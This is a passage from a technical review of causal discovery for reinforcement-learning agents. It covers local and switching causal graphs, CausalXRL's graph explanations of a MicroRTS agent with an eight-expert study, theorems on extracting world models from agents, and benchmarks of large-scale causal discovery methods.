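In a fixed graph, an arrow from the hand to a block means that the hand affects the block in at least some situations. Most of the time the two are not touching, and the hand has no effect on the block. Such a graph therefore becomes less informative as more things can touch. Wang and colleagues also tried a grid world with five objects of different weights, where heavy objects push light ones and light ones can stop heavy ones at the edge of the grid. Every object's position therefore depends on every other's at some time. The program recovered this graph perfectly, but the graph contained every possible arrow and so had no advantage over a dense model.

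A local causal graph contains only the arrows that hold in one context. Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) give two examples in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*. A self-driving car should obey the traffic light, but if a pedestrian is on the road, it has to stop whatever the light shows. For a home robot, objects in the next room matter only while the door is open.

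Some methods infer a new graph for every moment. Hwang and colleagues object that nobody can then tell under what circumstances a given graph holds, which makes it hard to interpret and hard to apply to new situations. Their program instead sorts situations into a limited number of groups, each with its own graph:

1. A neural network turns the present state and action into a list of numbers.
2. The program finds the closest match in a small "codebook" of learned lists. Each entry, or code, stands for one group of situations.
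3. A second network turns the code into a set of arrows.
4. The program predicts the next state using only the variables that those arrows allow.

Training rewards good predictions and penalises arrows in the graph. Dividing situations by whether the door is open would reduce the number of arrows, unlike dividing them by whether the lights are on, so training favours the division by door.

*SPARTAN* (2024) reports that existing methods struggle to learn accurate local graphs in complex settings. It learns these graphs by limiting which objects a network attends to.

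### An agent that looks for uncertain arrows

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds active exploration to this approach. In its main example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. A "meta causal graph" consists of several graphs and a rule that assigns each state to one of them. The states assigned to the same graph form a "meta state", and the graphs of any two meta states must differ by at least one arrow.

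The program uses the same kind of codebook, but gives each possible arrow a probability. The agent earns a curiosity reward equal to the total uncertainty (entropy) of these probabilities in its present situation:

R = Σᵢⱼ H(M̂ᵢⱼ)

Here M̂ᵢⱼ is the probability of an arrow from i to j. An arrow at 50% adds 0.69 to the reward, and one at 95% adds 0.20. The agent then intervenes on a variable. The program raises the probability of the arrow between that variable and another if the intervention makes the model's prediction for the other variable fit better, and lowers it if the fit gets worse.

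This reward does not help with confident mistakes. An agent that has only encountered unlocked doors may confidently predict that pushing opens doors, so it has no special reason to look for a locked one.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the program can recover the right groups, up to their labels, assuming that a single graph learned from mixed data contains every arrow present in any of the contexts. Merging two contexts can then only add arrows, and the penalty on arrows favours keeping the contexts apart. Allowing too many groups only produces duplicates. However, the assumption is doubtful for rare events. When Wang and colleagues' robot arm learned one graph from mixed data, the graph lacked many of the arrows that hold only during contact.

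The experiments use two environments. In the colour-changing one, the hidden graph depends on one object, the root. If the root is red, a sparse graph applies (a fork or a chain, depending on the version), and otherwise a full one. In the other environment, a robot arm works with a fixed box and a movable ball that attract each other only when both are red. To make prediction harder, the researchers corrupted some of the values with noise. The table shows averages over eight runs, with two corrupted objects in the colour tests:

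| Method | Prediction accuracy, fork | Prediction accuracy, chain | Reward, magnetic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed graph (Wang and colleagues) | 35.6% ± 1.9 | 34.9% ± 1.6 | 1.10 ± 0.67 |
| Switching graphs (Hwang and colleagues) | 57.8% ± 9.9 | 50.7% ± 10.1 | 2.77 ± 0.45 |
| Switching graphs with curiosity (Zhao and colleagues) | 63.2% ± 13.9 | 52.0% ± 6.6 | 3.19 ± 0.14 |

Letting the graph switch made a large difference. In the magnetic task, the fixed graph did worse than an ordinary dense network, which scored 2.10. The benefit of curiosity and interventions is much less certain, because the gains over Hwang and colleagues' method are mostly smaller than the spread between runs. A version labeled as lacking intervention verification scored only 48.3% on the fork test, but it slightly beat the full method on the chain test with four corrupted objects (50.6% against 49.8%).

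Interventions are also easier in these simulations than elsewhere. An action in the colour environment simply sets an object's colour. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real interventions require resources and that an agent may be unable to reach some states.

### Can a person read a graph that switches?

Each local graph is smaller than the full one, which should help, as small diagrams did in Kleinberg and Marsh's experiments. It also automatically leaves out whatever has no influence at the moment.

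In both codebook methods, a neural network chooses between the graphs, so a person can read each graph but not the conditions under which it applies. The groups are also unnamed. In the colour experiments, the researchers knew that a red root switched the graph because they had built the environment. Anyone else would have to look through the situations in each group and guess what they have in common. Duplicate groups add to this work. When Zhao and colleagues allowed four groups where two were enough, two of the learned graphs were similar, and another was quite different but seldom applied.

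Switching between graphs can also hide the most important influence. For example, when the DoorKey agent is in front of the locked door, the program might sort situations by whether the agent has the key. If the agent has the key, the door's next condition depends on whether the agent toggles it, but otherwise the door stays locked whatever the agent does. Having the key doesn't vary within either group, so neither graph has an arrow from key to door. Only the rule that picks the graph captures the key's influence, and that rule is unreadable. A fixed graph would show the arrow, but not when the key matters.

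One remedy would be to tie the switch to something people can already name, such as the robot's action. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a model for robot arms that draws a new graph for each action under consideration. If the gripper pushes a red block into a blue one, the graph has arrows from gripper to red and from red to blue. If it grasps the red block instead, the arrow from red to blue may disappear. An overseer could compare the graphs for different actions, but the arrows also depend on hidden estimates of mass and friction. The paper describes planned experiments and has no results yet.

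A method can also select the wrong graph in an unfamiliar situation. Wang and colleagues compared their fixed graph with neural production systems, an older method that picks each variable's cause according to the present state. In one colour-changing task, the fixed graph predicted 97.3% of colours correctly on both familiar and unfamiliar states. The older method fell from 88.0% on familiar states to 35.7% on unfamiliar ones, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its picking the wrong causes. That method allows each variable only one cause at a time, so the codebook methods may not fail as badly. Still, an overseer cannot tell from a small, tidy graph alone that it belongs to a different situation.

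## A strategy-game agent explained with a learned graph

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) explain a game-playing agent using graphs with variables named by experts and arrows learned by a program. They then watched eight experienced players use the graphs, a step Yu and colleagues had left out.

In Madumal and colleagues' action influence models, every arrow carries an action. Zhang and colleagues object that when a player commands many units at once, such arrows mostly restate the rules. For example, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base would be there whenever the units attack it, which anyone watching the game can see. Zhang and colleagues instead draw arrows between counts of units, with no action attached.

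### From a grid of numbers to unit counts

MicroRTS is a small strategy game built for research. Two players gather resources, put up buildings and fight on a 16 by 16 grid. A base produces workers, and a barracks produces three kinds of soldier: light, heavy and ranged. A heavy unit does four points of damage but only to a neighbouring cell, while a ranged unit does one point from up to three cells away. The agent plays blue against COAC, a program that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition and plays red.

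The agent observes 27 numbers for each cell, or 6,912 in all. The graph replaces them with counts of each unit type on each side, such as blue ranged units or red barracks. Game experts proposed these variables, and simple fixed rules compute them from the grid.

For richer games, Zhang and colleagues describe a longer procedure for agreeing on variables before the program learns any arrows between them. Experts watch replays and separately propose variables, each with a name, a definition and a reason. They discuss conflicts while looking at the same clip, and one person can overturn a majority by pointing to a moment where a variable fails. They then take a vote weighted by confidence, and someone checks the extraction program against expert labels on new clips.

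### One regression for each pair

The program learns the graph as follows:

1. It replays the agent's games and records the counts whenever at least one of them changes.
2. For each ordered pair of variables j and i, it fits a model that predicts the next change in i from j and the other counts. The model is a set of Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which adds up many small decision trees and gives a range of plausible answers.
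3. It makes two predictions that differ only in the value of j. The gap between them is the estimated effect: τ = f(j = 1, others) − f(j = 0, others).
4. It draws an arrow from j to i if the middle 95% of the estimates lies entirely above or entirely below zero.

The program standardises the counts first, so 0 stands for a variable's average and 1 for one standard deviation above it. An effect of −0.88 therefore means that raising one side's count by one standard deviation lowers the other side's count by 0.88 of its own standard deviations, not that one more unit on one side removes 0.88 units from the other.

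Six unit types on each side give 12 counts and 132 ordered pairs. If the intervals behaved like ordinary confidence intervals and no count affected any other, the 95% rule would still produce six or seven arrows by chance, although Zhang and colleagues call it conservative.

The rule can also miss real effects. Zhang and colleagues redrew the graph with intervals of 90%, 95% and 99%. Going from 90% to 95% removed five arrows, three of which follow directly from the rules of the game: bases produce workers (the blue arrow), barracks produce heavy units and workers build barracks (both red). The rules are the closest thing to ground truth here, and the graph at the paper's usual threshold lacks these three arrows, possibly because some counts, such as the number of bases, hardly vary during a game and so give the program little to learn from.

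### Barracks, ranged units and heavy units

The program produces two kinds of graph. The global graph summarises all the recorded games and shows which counts affect which, such as an arrow from the number of blue barracks to the number of blue light units, but it doesn't show the size or sign of the effects. A local graph describes one moment. To build it, the program feeds the counts at that moment into the models it has already fitted, keeps the arrows whose effects are clear at that moment, and labels each with a strength.

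In the paper's main example, a blue worker is constructing a barracks while red, which built its barracks first, is already producing a heavy unit. The local graph has these arrows, among others:

- More blue barracks lead to more blue ranged units.
- More blue ranged units lead to fewer red heavy units, and so do more blue heavy units.
- More blue ranged units lead to fewer blue heavy units (−0.88), and more blue heavy units lead to fewer blue ranged units (−0.55).

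Zhang and colleagues read the chain from blue barracks through blue ranged units to red heavy units as a promising strategy for blue. The agent later produced a ranged unit from the new barracks, and that unit destroyed a red heavy unit. The researchers also simulated an alternative in which blue produces more heavy units, and a blue heavy unit later destroyed a red one.

These outcomes are weak evidence for the arrows, because the red unit might have fallen anyway. A proper check would be to play on from the same position many times, with and without the extra unit, and compare the average number of red heavies. This should be practical in a simulator, and it would test the arrow's strength as well as its direction.

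### How well the graph predicts the agent's moves

Zhang and colleagues tested faithfulness by using local graphs to predict the agent's actions in four environments, including CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and PongDuel (a two-player version of Pong). They ran trained agents for 200 episodes and compared the graphs with two simpler surrogate models, a linear model and a single decision tree.

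| Environment | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | **94.1%** | 91.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | **88.7%** |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | **90.2%** |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | **86.0%** |

In CartPole the plain decision tree did better, and a person can read a small tree directly. The graph led by 1.9 to 5.7 percentage points in the other three.

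That lead is hard to attribute to the causal structure. The graph method makes a BART prediction for each parent of the action and averages the predictions, weighted by the strength of the arrows. BART combines many trees, so it may beat a single tree with or without a graph. A fairer comparison would be with BART given all the state variables and no graph. Each prediction also uses variables that the graph does not list as causes, so the accuracy doesn't come from the parents alone. The test also leaves out every moment when the graph had no arrow into the action and so offered no explanation.

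The test also used different graphs from the strategy graphs people read. Its variables were the original state features and the agent's actions, while the strategy graphs contain unit counts and no actions. High accuracy on this test is therefore weak evidence about whether blue ranged units really reduce red heavies.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that in research on language models, evidence that one quantity predicts another doesn't support a claim about what would happen if somebody changed the first. This is true even when the prediction is perfect. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues ask how the number of enemy heavies would change if the number of allied barracks increased, and answering that question requires a claim of this kind.

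### Eight experts

The eight participants each had more than seven years of experience with strategy games and had played for over 1,000 hours on average. In video calls, they learned the rules of MicroRTS and some basics of causality, and all passed a quiz on the first attempt. They watched a clip, wrote down the dependencies they noticed, and compared their lists with the global graph.

They then answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next, with the local graph for some questions and without it for others. They got 8 of 8 right with the graph and 4 of 8 without it.

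Zhang and colleagues say the study was too small for a statistical comparison and call its results exploratory. A rough calculation supports their caution. Judging by the totals, each expert seems to have answered one question in each condition. If so, four experts did better with the graph and none did worse. Even if the graph made no difference, a split this lopsided in either direction would occur one time in eight.

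The two conditions differed in more than the graph. Only participants without the graph could scroll back through earlier states. They could also inspect SHAP values, which score how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. The study compared two sets of tools, so its result can't isolate the effect of adding a causal graph to what an overseer already has.

One example question asked which type of blue unit would be affected first if red increased its heavy units. This was close to a test of reading the graph, since a participant who had it could look for the arrows leaving red heavies. The other example question, which is nearer to real oversight, asked how the agent would respond to red's heavy units and offered eight plans, such as building a barracks and then more ranged units.

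Participants rated the explanations highly on a scale from 1 to 5. Local graphs averaged 4.63 for helping them understand the agent, and between 4.00 and 4.75 on three questions about trust. The global graph averaged 4.50 for understanding but only 3.75 for containing enough information, and one expert wanted an indication of whether each effect was positive or negative. The questionnaire asked only about the causal graphs, so these ratings have no comparison group. The StarCraft II study had one, and there causal explanations made no significant difference to trust.

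The pair of negative arrows between blue ranged and blue heavy units at first confused the same expert. More of each leads to fewer of the other, which can look like a contradiction. After the experimenter explained the loop, the expert accepted it as a trade-off in production. These two arrows are among the least stable in the paper, since both disappear from the global graph at the 99% level, but the expert had no way of seeing this uncertainty.

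### Causes missing from the graph

Zhang and colleagues interpret an arrow as an effect by assuming that no common cause of the recorded variables is missing from the data. This is doubtful for the production loop, because a graph of unit counts leaves out the resources in hand. A ranged unit and a heavy unit each cost two resources and come from the same barracks, so resources spent on one cannot be spent on the other. If a referee gave blue three free ranged units, blue could still afford as many heavy units as before, although the agent might choose to build fewer.

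A second gap is in the algorithm. When it estimates what affects the change in red heavy units, it controls for every other count but not for the current number of red heavies. Suppose that red has heavies in half of the records. The agent responds to them by building ranged units, so it has many ranged units in 80% of those records and in 20% of the rest. Suppose also that the ranged units are useless, and that whenever red has heavies, it has a 30% chance of losing one in the next record. Red will then lose a heavy in 24% of the records with many ranged units (0.8 × 0.3) and in 6% of those with few (0.2 × 0.3). The algorithm would estimate a strong effect where there is none. In practice, controlling for other counts, such as red barracks, may correct part of the error. More data would not help, because the interval would only narrow around the wrong number.

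The agent also sees far more than the program. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025) shows that conditional probabilities can mislead a learner about the effects of actions when the data come from a policy that used more information than the learner has. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of a coach who studies when players should shoot. An injury affects both whether a player shoots and whether the shot goes in. The player knows about the injury and can allow for it, but the coach cannot. A program that sees only unit counts is in the coach's position. The agent may build ranged units because red's heavies have wandered into the open, where they would soon have died anyway.

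Zhang and colleagues control for one common cause, the time elapsed in the game, because many counts grow as a game goes on and would otherwise appear to affect one another. They leave time and its arrows out of the displayed local graphs to avoid misinterpretation. This makes the graphs tidier, but it could hide from an overseer that an agent is following a script. If an agent always builds a barracks at step 100, whatever red is doing, its graph would show few or no causes for the barracks and would omit the arrow from time, which explains the behaviour.

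### When one variable lumps different things together

Even with every common cause measured, an arrow can be meaningless if its variable mixes things that have different effects. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this with total cholesterol, which is made up of two kinds. In their hypothetical example, LDL cholesterol promotes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Total cholesterol is "medium" when one of them is high and the other low:

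| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium could therefore produce a risk of 10% or 80%, depending on the diet or drug used. Given how common the two kinds are in the example, people with medium cholesterol have an observed risk of 61%, which is right for neither treatment. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They add that a randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would give a single number without showing that another way of lowering cholesterol would have given a different one.

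Lumping would be harmless if the risk depended only on the total, because every way of reaching a medium total would then have the same effect on the heart. The effects on other diseases might still differ, so a variable can be good enough for one arrow in the graph but too coarse for another.

Unit counts are open to the same objection. The count is three whether three ranged units are within three cells of a red heavy, where they can attack it, or behind their own base, where they cannot. "Blue workers" combines workers that gather resources with workers that fight. The estimated effect of a count is an average over the ways this agent normally uses its units, so it may predict this agent's games well but be wrong about a unit that somebody adds by hand. This matters in practice because the interface lets users change the board by clicking on it. A user who adds a ranged unit has to put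 it in a particular cell, and the graph does not specify which one.

The choice of variables also determines whether an action changes one variable or several, as Spirtes points out in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. For example, building a barracks costs five resources, so it changes two variables in a graph that includes money but appears to change only one in a graph that leaves money out.

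One way to avoid ambiguous variables is to learn a summary and check it against interventions. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add small random shifts to an agent's actions and record how its total reward changes. They then compress the whole episode into a single variable, Z, that causes the reward. They train Z so that two calculations give nearly the same result: shifting the real actions and then computing the summary, or computing the summary and then making the corresponding shift in a simple two-variable model. Total cholesterol would fail this test, because treatments that change it by the same amount lead to different risks. For one class of systems, they prove that an exact summary, if one exists, is unique apart from its scale and zero point.

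They applied the method to a pendulum and to a robot that plays table tennis. Its drawback is the reverse of CausalXRL's. Z responds to interventions as a cause should, but the method doesn't name it, so a person has to work out its meaning from the states and actions that contribute to it.

### A surrogate for behaviour

Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as "causal surrogates of the trained policy's behavior" and say they are not trying to recover the agent's internal reasoning. The lay summary of *CausalXRL* on the conference's website is less careful and says the graphs reveal "the reasons behind specific decisions".

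The unit-count graphs describe more than the policy's behavior. Red's barracks and heavy units belong to the opponent, COAC, so arrows between them describe COAC's habits and the game's rules. The arrow from blue barracks to blue light units reflects both the rule that barracks can produce light units and this agent's choice to produce them. An overseer can't tell from the graph which arrows would change if the agent were retrained and which would change if it met another opponent.

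A surrogate that matches the agent in every recorded game can also fail in new ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for agents that choose the best action according to an internal causal model. In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, whose effects also involve blood pressure. In training, A succeeds for 40% of patients and B for 60%. The AI must then choose for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. One internal model that fits all the training data gives A a 20% chance of success for these patients and B 80%. Another fits the data equally well but gives A 80% and B 40%. The AI's behaviour in training cannot show which model it has, so nobody can use it to predict which treatment the AI will now choose. Bellot and colleagues also derive the exact condition under which the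 data rule out certain choices.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it chooses well under a large enough range of changes to that environment. Their proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices under those changes.

The idea works with one variable. Suppose a robot guesses whether a door is open and earns a point if it is right. The door is open with probability p, which the robot has learned but we don't know. We tell the robot that we will force the door open with probability q and otherwise leave it alone, so the door will be open with probability q + (1 − q)p. As we raise q, a robot that guesses optimally switches from "shut" to "open" when this probability reaches one half. If it switches at q = 0.286, then p = (0.5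 − q)/(1 − q) = 0.3. To test for an arrow from another variable to the door, such as whether a guard is present, we repeat the procedure with that variable held fixed at each of its values. If the switching point depends on the guard, the guard affects the door.

Richens and Everitt show that such switching points determine the whole graph and all its probabilities, for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the agent's score. For agents that choose imperfectly the extracted model is approximate, with errors that shrink as the choices improve, and it may lack weak arrows. The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

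- The variables are given, each has a finite number of values, and they include all common causes. The scoring rule is also known.
- The agent does well under every "local" intervention, meaning any change to a variable's value that does not depend on the other variables, and under random mixtures of these. This includes changes to variables that it cannot observe.
- Its decision does not affect the variables that determine its score. This excludes most game playing and robot control.
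- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and the probabilities are not finely balanced so that an effect cancels out.

Richens and Everitt expect that the third assumption can go, since it mainly simplifies the proofs. A later theorem covers environments that the agent's actions do change. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n steps to achieve in order, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show how to recover the probability P of any transition between states from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

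√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent handles 51-step goals perfectly, the error for a transition with a probability of one half is at most 0.1. An agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned such a model. The theorem also takes the states and actions as given, and it yields a table of transition probabilities, not a graph over named variables.

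We can conclude little about the MicroRTS agent from either theorem. Zhang and colleagues studied it against one opponent and did not test it under the range of changes or goals that the theorems require. More generally, the theorems concern what someone who already has the right variables can infer from an agent's choices. They do not locate a causal model inside the neural network or guarantee that any part of the network corresponds to "blue barracks".

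Finding such a part requires experiments on the network itself. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal values, edited it, and saw the predicted moves change to match the edited board.

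## Learning graphs over hundreds of variables

Most of the agents discussed so far needed only small graphs. Yu and colleagues picked six of the hundreds of variables in StarCraft II because their independence tests could not handle more, and Wang and colleagues described the state of their robot arm with 23 numbers. A robot working in a real building would probably need hundreds of variables, since every door, light, movable object and joint has its own state. The number of possible graphs grows too fast with the number of variables for any program to try them all, and even a low error rate per arrow adds up to many wrong arrows in a large graph.

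### Too many graphs to try

Three variables allow 25 causal graphs without loops. According to OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, five variables allow 29,281 and ten allow 4,175,098,976,430,598,143, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion graphs per second would need 132 years for the ten-variable graphs. MathWorld's *Acyclic Digraph* gives the formula for n variables, starting from a₀ = 1:

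aₙ = Σₖ (−1)ᵏ⁻¹ · C(n, k) · 2^(k(n−k)) · aₙ₋ₖ, for k from 1 to n

There are C(n, k) ways to choose k variables to have no causes. Each of them may or may not point to each of the other n − k variables, which form a smaller graph of their own. The alternating signs correct for counting the same graph more than once. For three variables, the sum is 36 − 12 + 1 = 25.

A good program skips most of these graphs, but skipping helps only up to a point. Chickering, Meek and Heckerman (2012), in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, prove that finding the simplest graph that fits the data is NP-hard. No known method always finds that graph in a time that grows only moderately with the number of variables. The result holds even if the program has unlimited data and instant, perfect answers to every independence question, and even if no variable has more than three parents.

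The proof concerns the worst case. It starts from the problem of deciding whether deleting a given number of arrows from a diagram can break all its loops, which was already known to be hard. Chickering and colleagues turn each arrow into seven measured variables and one hidden variable, so that a fast program for causal discovery would also solve the loop problem. Causal discovery can be easier without hidden variables. If the independences in the data exactly match a graph over the measured variables, and the program is given a limit on the number of parents each variable has, the number of tests it needs grows only as a power of the number of variables. Chickering and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold in most real problems.

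Even polynomial growth can make causal discovery impractical. Zhang and colleagues put the worst-case complexity of independence testing at n^(k+2) for n variables with at most k neighbours each. With 200 variables there are 19,900 pairs, and testing each pair with every possible set of three other variables held fixed would take about 25 billion tests. CausalXRL avoids this by fitting a single regression for each ordered pair, so the number of regressions grows with n².

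### What time order saves

Chickering and colleagues note that the search also becomes manageable if the program is given an order in which causes come before their effects and the independences in the data match some graph, possibly one with hidden variables. An agent's time-stamped records supply such an order if no variable affects another within the same time step. The graph then cannot contain loops, so the program can choose each variable's parents separately.

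This separation matters more than the number of graphs. Ten variables at the present step and ten at the next allow 2¹⁰⁰ graphs, far more than the 4.2 × 10¹⁸ above. But each variable at the next step has only 1,024 possible sets of parents, so a program can run ten separate searches, comparing 10,240 sets in total, instead of searching over whole graphs.

With 200 variables, each variable at the next time step has 2²⁰⁰ possible parent sets, too many to check. Allowing at most three parents reduces this to 1,333,501 sets per variable, or about 267 million in all. If each set takes a millisecond, one processor could check them all in about three days.

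If the relationships are linear, a program doesn't need to compare parent sets. Joy and Zheleva (2026), in *TriOpt*, prove that with a known order and unlimited data, one ordinary regression per variable recovers the whole graph. The program predicts each variable from all the earlier ones, and the coefficients equal the strengths of the arrows, with zero where there is no arrow. This works because the noise in each variable is unrelated to the earlier variables.

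The theorem assumes that the noise terms are uncorrelated, which rules out most hidden common causes. It also assumes that every variable has some noise of its own, but this fails in grid worlds with redundant variables, such as two that both record the key's location.

Time order also does nothing about effects that rarely appear in the records, such as the key's effect on the door.

### Two thousand false arrows

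Suppose a program tests every ordered pair among 200 variables for an arrow from the first to the second. There are 200 × 199 = 39,800 such pairs. If no variable affects any other and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the program will draw 1,990 false arrows on average, whether or not the tests are independent.

Suppose there are 400 real arrows and the program finds every one. It would still draw about 1,970 false arrows, so only about one in six of its arrows would be real.

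The program can use a stricter threshold for each test. Dividing 5% by 39,800 gives a threshold of about one in 800,000, which keeps the chance of even one false arrow below 5%. An estimated effect must then lie about 4.8 standard errors from zero, instead of 2. If a real effect's estimate lies three standard errors from zero on average, the program finds it 85% of the time under the old threshold but only 3% of the time under the new one. Getting back to 85% takes roughly four times as much data.

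A stricter threshold therefore produces fewer false arrows but more missing ones. An overseer can question a false arrow because it appears in the graph, but nothing in the graph indicates that an arrow is missing.

### Four families of methods

Programs based on independence tests are the oldest of the main families. The standard ones are PC, which assumes no hidden common causes, and FCI, which allows them. Both can use flexible tests that detect nonlinear relationships, but these tests are slow. Suhr, Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability–Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery*, gave each run 24 hours, but the two programs did not finish all the runs with 50 variables and 2,000 samples.

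Score search scores each variable's proposed parents separately and adds up the scores. TOPIC, a recent program of this kind, places the variables in causal order one at a time. After placing a variable, it adds the outgoing arrows that improve the score and removes any arrows that are now redundant. The number of models it must fit grows with the cube of the number of variables.

Continuous optimisation adjusts the strengths of all possible arrows together, much as one trains a neural network, instead of searching step by step. NOTEARS, the first program to use it, stores these strengths in a table W. It rules out loops by requiring h(W) = 0, where h is a smooth function that equals zero only if the graph has no loops.

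Learning nonlinear equations and the graph at the same time can go wrong because the equations may adapt to the program's current graph. Suhr and colleagues froze the equations that three such programs had learned and used them to rank the true graph against 1,000 random ones. None of the three programs' equations reliably ranked the true graph first. A simpler score, which fits new curves for each graph, consistently ranked it first, even though its curves could not fully represent the true relationships.

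With pretrained networks, most of the computation happens in advance. Researchers generate thousands of random graphs, simulate data from each, and train a neural network to recover the graph from the data. Given a new dataset, the network outputs a graph in a single pass. AVICI, CDFM and CauScale all work this way.

### CauScale

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CauScale*, built a pretrained network for graphs with up to 1,000 variables. It works as follows:

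1. The network receives a table with a row for each sample and a column for each variable, plus a mark on every value that an experimenter set from outside.
2. It also receives the inverse covariance matrix, which shows how strongly each pair of variables is linearly related once all the others are held fixed. This serves as a first guess at the links, without directions.
3. One part of the network processes the samples and another processes the pairs of variables. In each of ten blocks, the first part passes a summary of the relationships it has found to the second.
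4. After every few blocks, the network averages the samples in groups of two, which halves the amount of data still to process.
5. For each pair of variables, the network gives three probabilities: no arrow, an arrow one way, or an arrow the other way.

CauScale's largest memory saving comes from how it applies attention, the weighting technique that Yu and colleagues also used. It stores one table of weights between variables for all samples, whereas an ordinary network of this type would store a separate table for each. With 1,000 samples, this reduces the memory needed for these weights by a factor of 1,000.

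Peng and colleagues trained CauScale for about 40 hours on eight graphics processors, using graphs of 10 to 500 variables. The relationships in the training data were either linear or generated by small random neural networks. The researchers then tested it on new graphs using average precision, which measures how consistently the real arrows come first when all possible arrows are ranked by probability. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one would score about 4% in the test with 100 variables and 400 arrows.

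On linear data, CauScale scored 99.6% with 100 variables and 96.6% with 1,000 variables, which is twice as many as in any training graph. It took 0.8 seconds on the larger graphs, compared with three hours for NOTEARS. With 100 variables and types of relationship absent from the training data, its score fell to 84.4% for sigmoid functions, where effects level off at high values, and to 50.3% for polynomials. The polynomial data was hard for all the programs, and the next best scored 41.9%.

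These tests included interventions on every variable, one at a time, which a robot could rarely carry out. Peng and colleagues also tested CauScale on purely observational data:

| Relationship | In the training data? | 100 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| Neural network | Yes | 86.0% | 71.8% |
| Sigmoid | No | 76.4% | 63.1% |
| Polynomial | No | 45.3% | 28.7% |

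Even 28.7% is far better than chance, since only one in 500 possible arrows is real in the larger graphs. But the learned graph as a whole was less accurate than an empty one. Its structural Hamming distance from the true graph was 2,074, while an empty graph would have scored 2,000, the number of arrows in the true graph. With interventions the distance rose to 3,985 on average, and all five learned graphs contained loops.

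A user with real data would not know which row of the table applies. The network returns probabilities in the same format whether or not the data resemble its training set. Peng and colleagues advise treating its graphs as hypotheses for experts to check.

### Speed against accuracy

Suhr and colleagues compared the families on the same nonlinear data, with 25 to 1,600 variables. Each graph had 1.5 arrows per variable, and each dataset had 2,500 samples and no interventions. They also tested score matching, a family of methods that work out the order of the variables from the shape of the data's probability distribution.

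The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of drawn arrows that are real with the share of real arrows the program draws. A perfect graph scores 1. A dash means the program produced no result.

| Program | Family | 25 variables | 100 | 800 | 1,600 | Time for 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Score matching | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.34 | – | 13 hours |
| SDCD | Continuous optimisation | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 137 seconds |
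| CauScale | Pretrained network | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 12 seconds |
| TOPIC | Score search | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 | – | 13 hours |
| SPADE | Score search | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 99 seconds |

Suhr and colleagues developed SPADE after noticing that TOPIC was slow because it rereads the full data each time it evaluates a new set of parents, even though most of these sets overlap. SPADE describes each variable's possible effects with a fixed set of curves and computes once how every curve relates to every other curve and to every variable. It can then score any set of parents from the stored results without rereading the data.

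The researchers' comparison favors their own program, because the test data have Gaussian noise, which suits the version in the table. On data with more varied relationships and noise, that version reached 0.72 for 100 variables, a version with a more flexible noise model reached 0.83, and TOPIC reached 0.62.

Nearly all of SPADE's errors were missed arrows. With 1,600 variables, 98.6% of the arrows it drew were real, but it found only 62% of the real arrows. With 100 variables, increasing the number of samples from 2,500 to 80,000 raised the share of real arrows it found from 64% to 92%.

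CauScale's F1 score, by contrast, fell from 0.66 with 2,500 samples to 0.57 with 10,000, and it ran out of memory with 20,000. Suhr and colleagues suspect a mismatch with its training, and Peng and colleagues had themselves found that its accuracy peaked at 2,000 samples. This is a drawback for agents in simulators, which can collect as many records as needed.

However, many of CauScale's errors were arrows pointing the wrong way. When links are counted regardless of direction, it scored 0.86 with 100 variables, ahead of SPADE's 0.78. With 800 variables, SPADE was ahead on links as well, by 0.77 to 0.70. Time stamps would settle the direction of most arrows in an agent's records, so CauScale might do better there than in the table. The study had no time-stamped data, so this is a guess.

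### Finding the order first

If the order of the variables is unknown, TriOpt estimates it before running its regressions. It looks for a variable that affects none of the others, removes it, and repeats until none are left. Earlier programs recalculated a large matrix from scratch after each removal, while TriOpt makes a small correction to the existing matrix. With 1,000 variables, its fastest version took 93% to 97% less time than three continuous-optimisation programs, and its graphs were usually at least as accurate.

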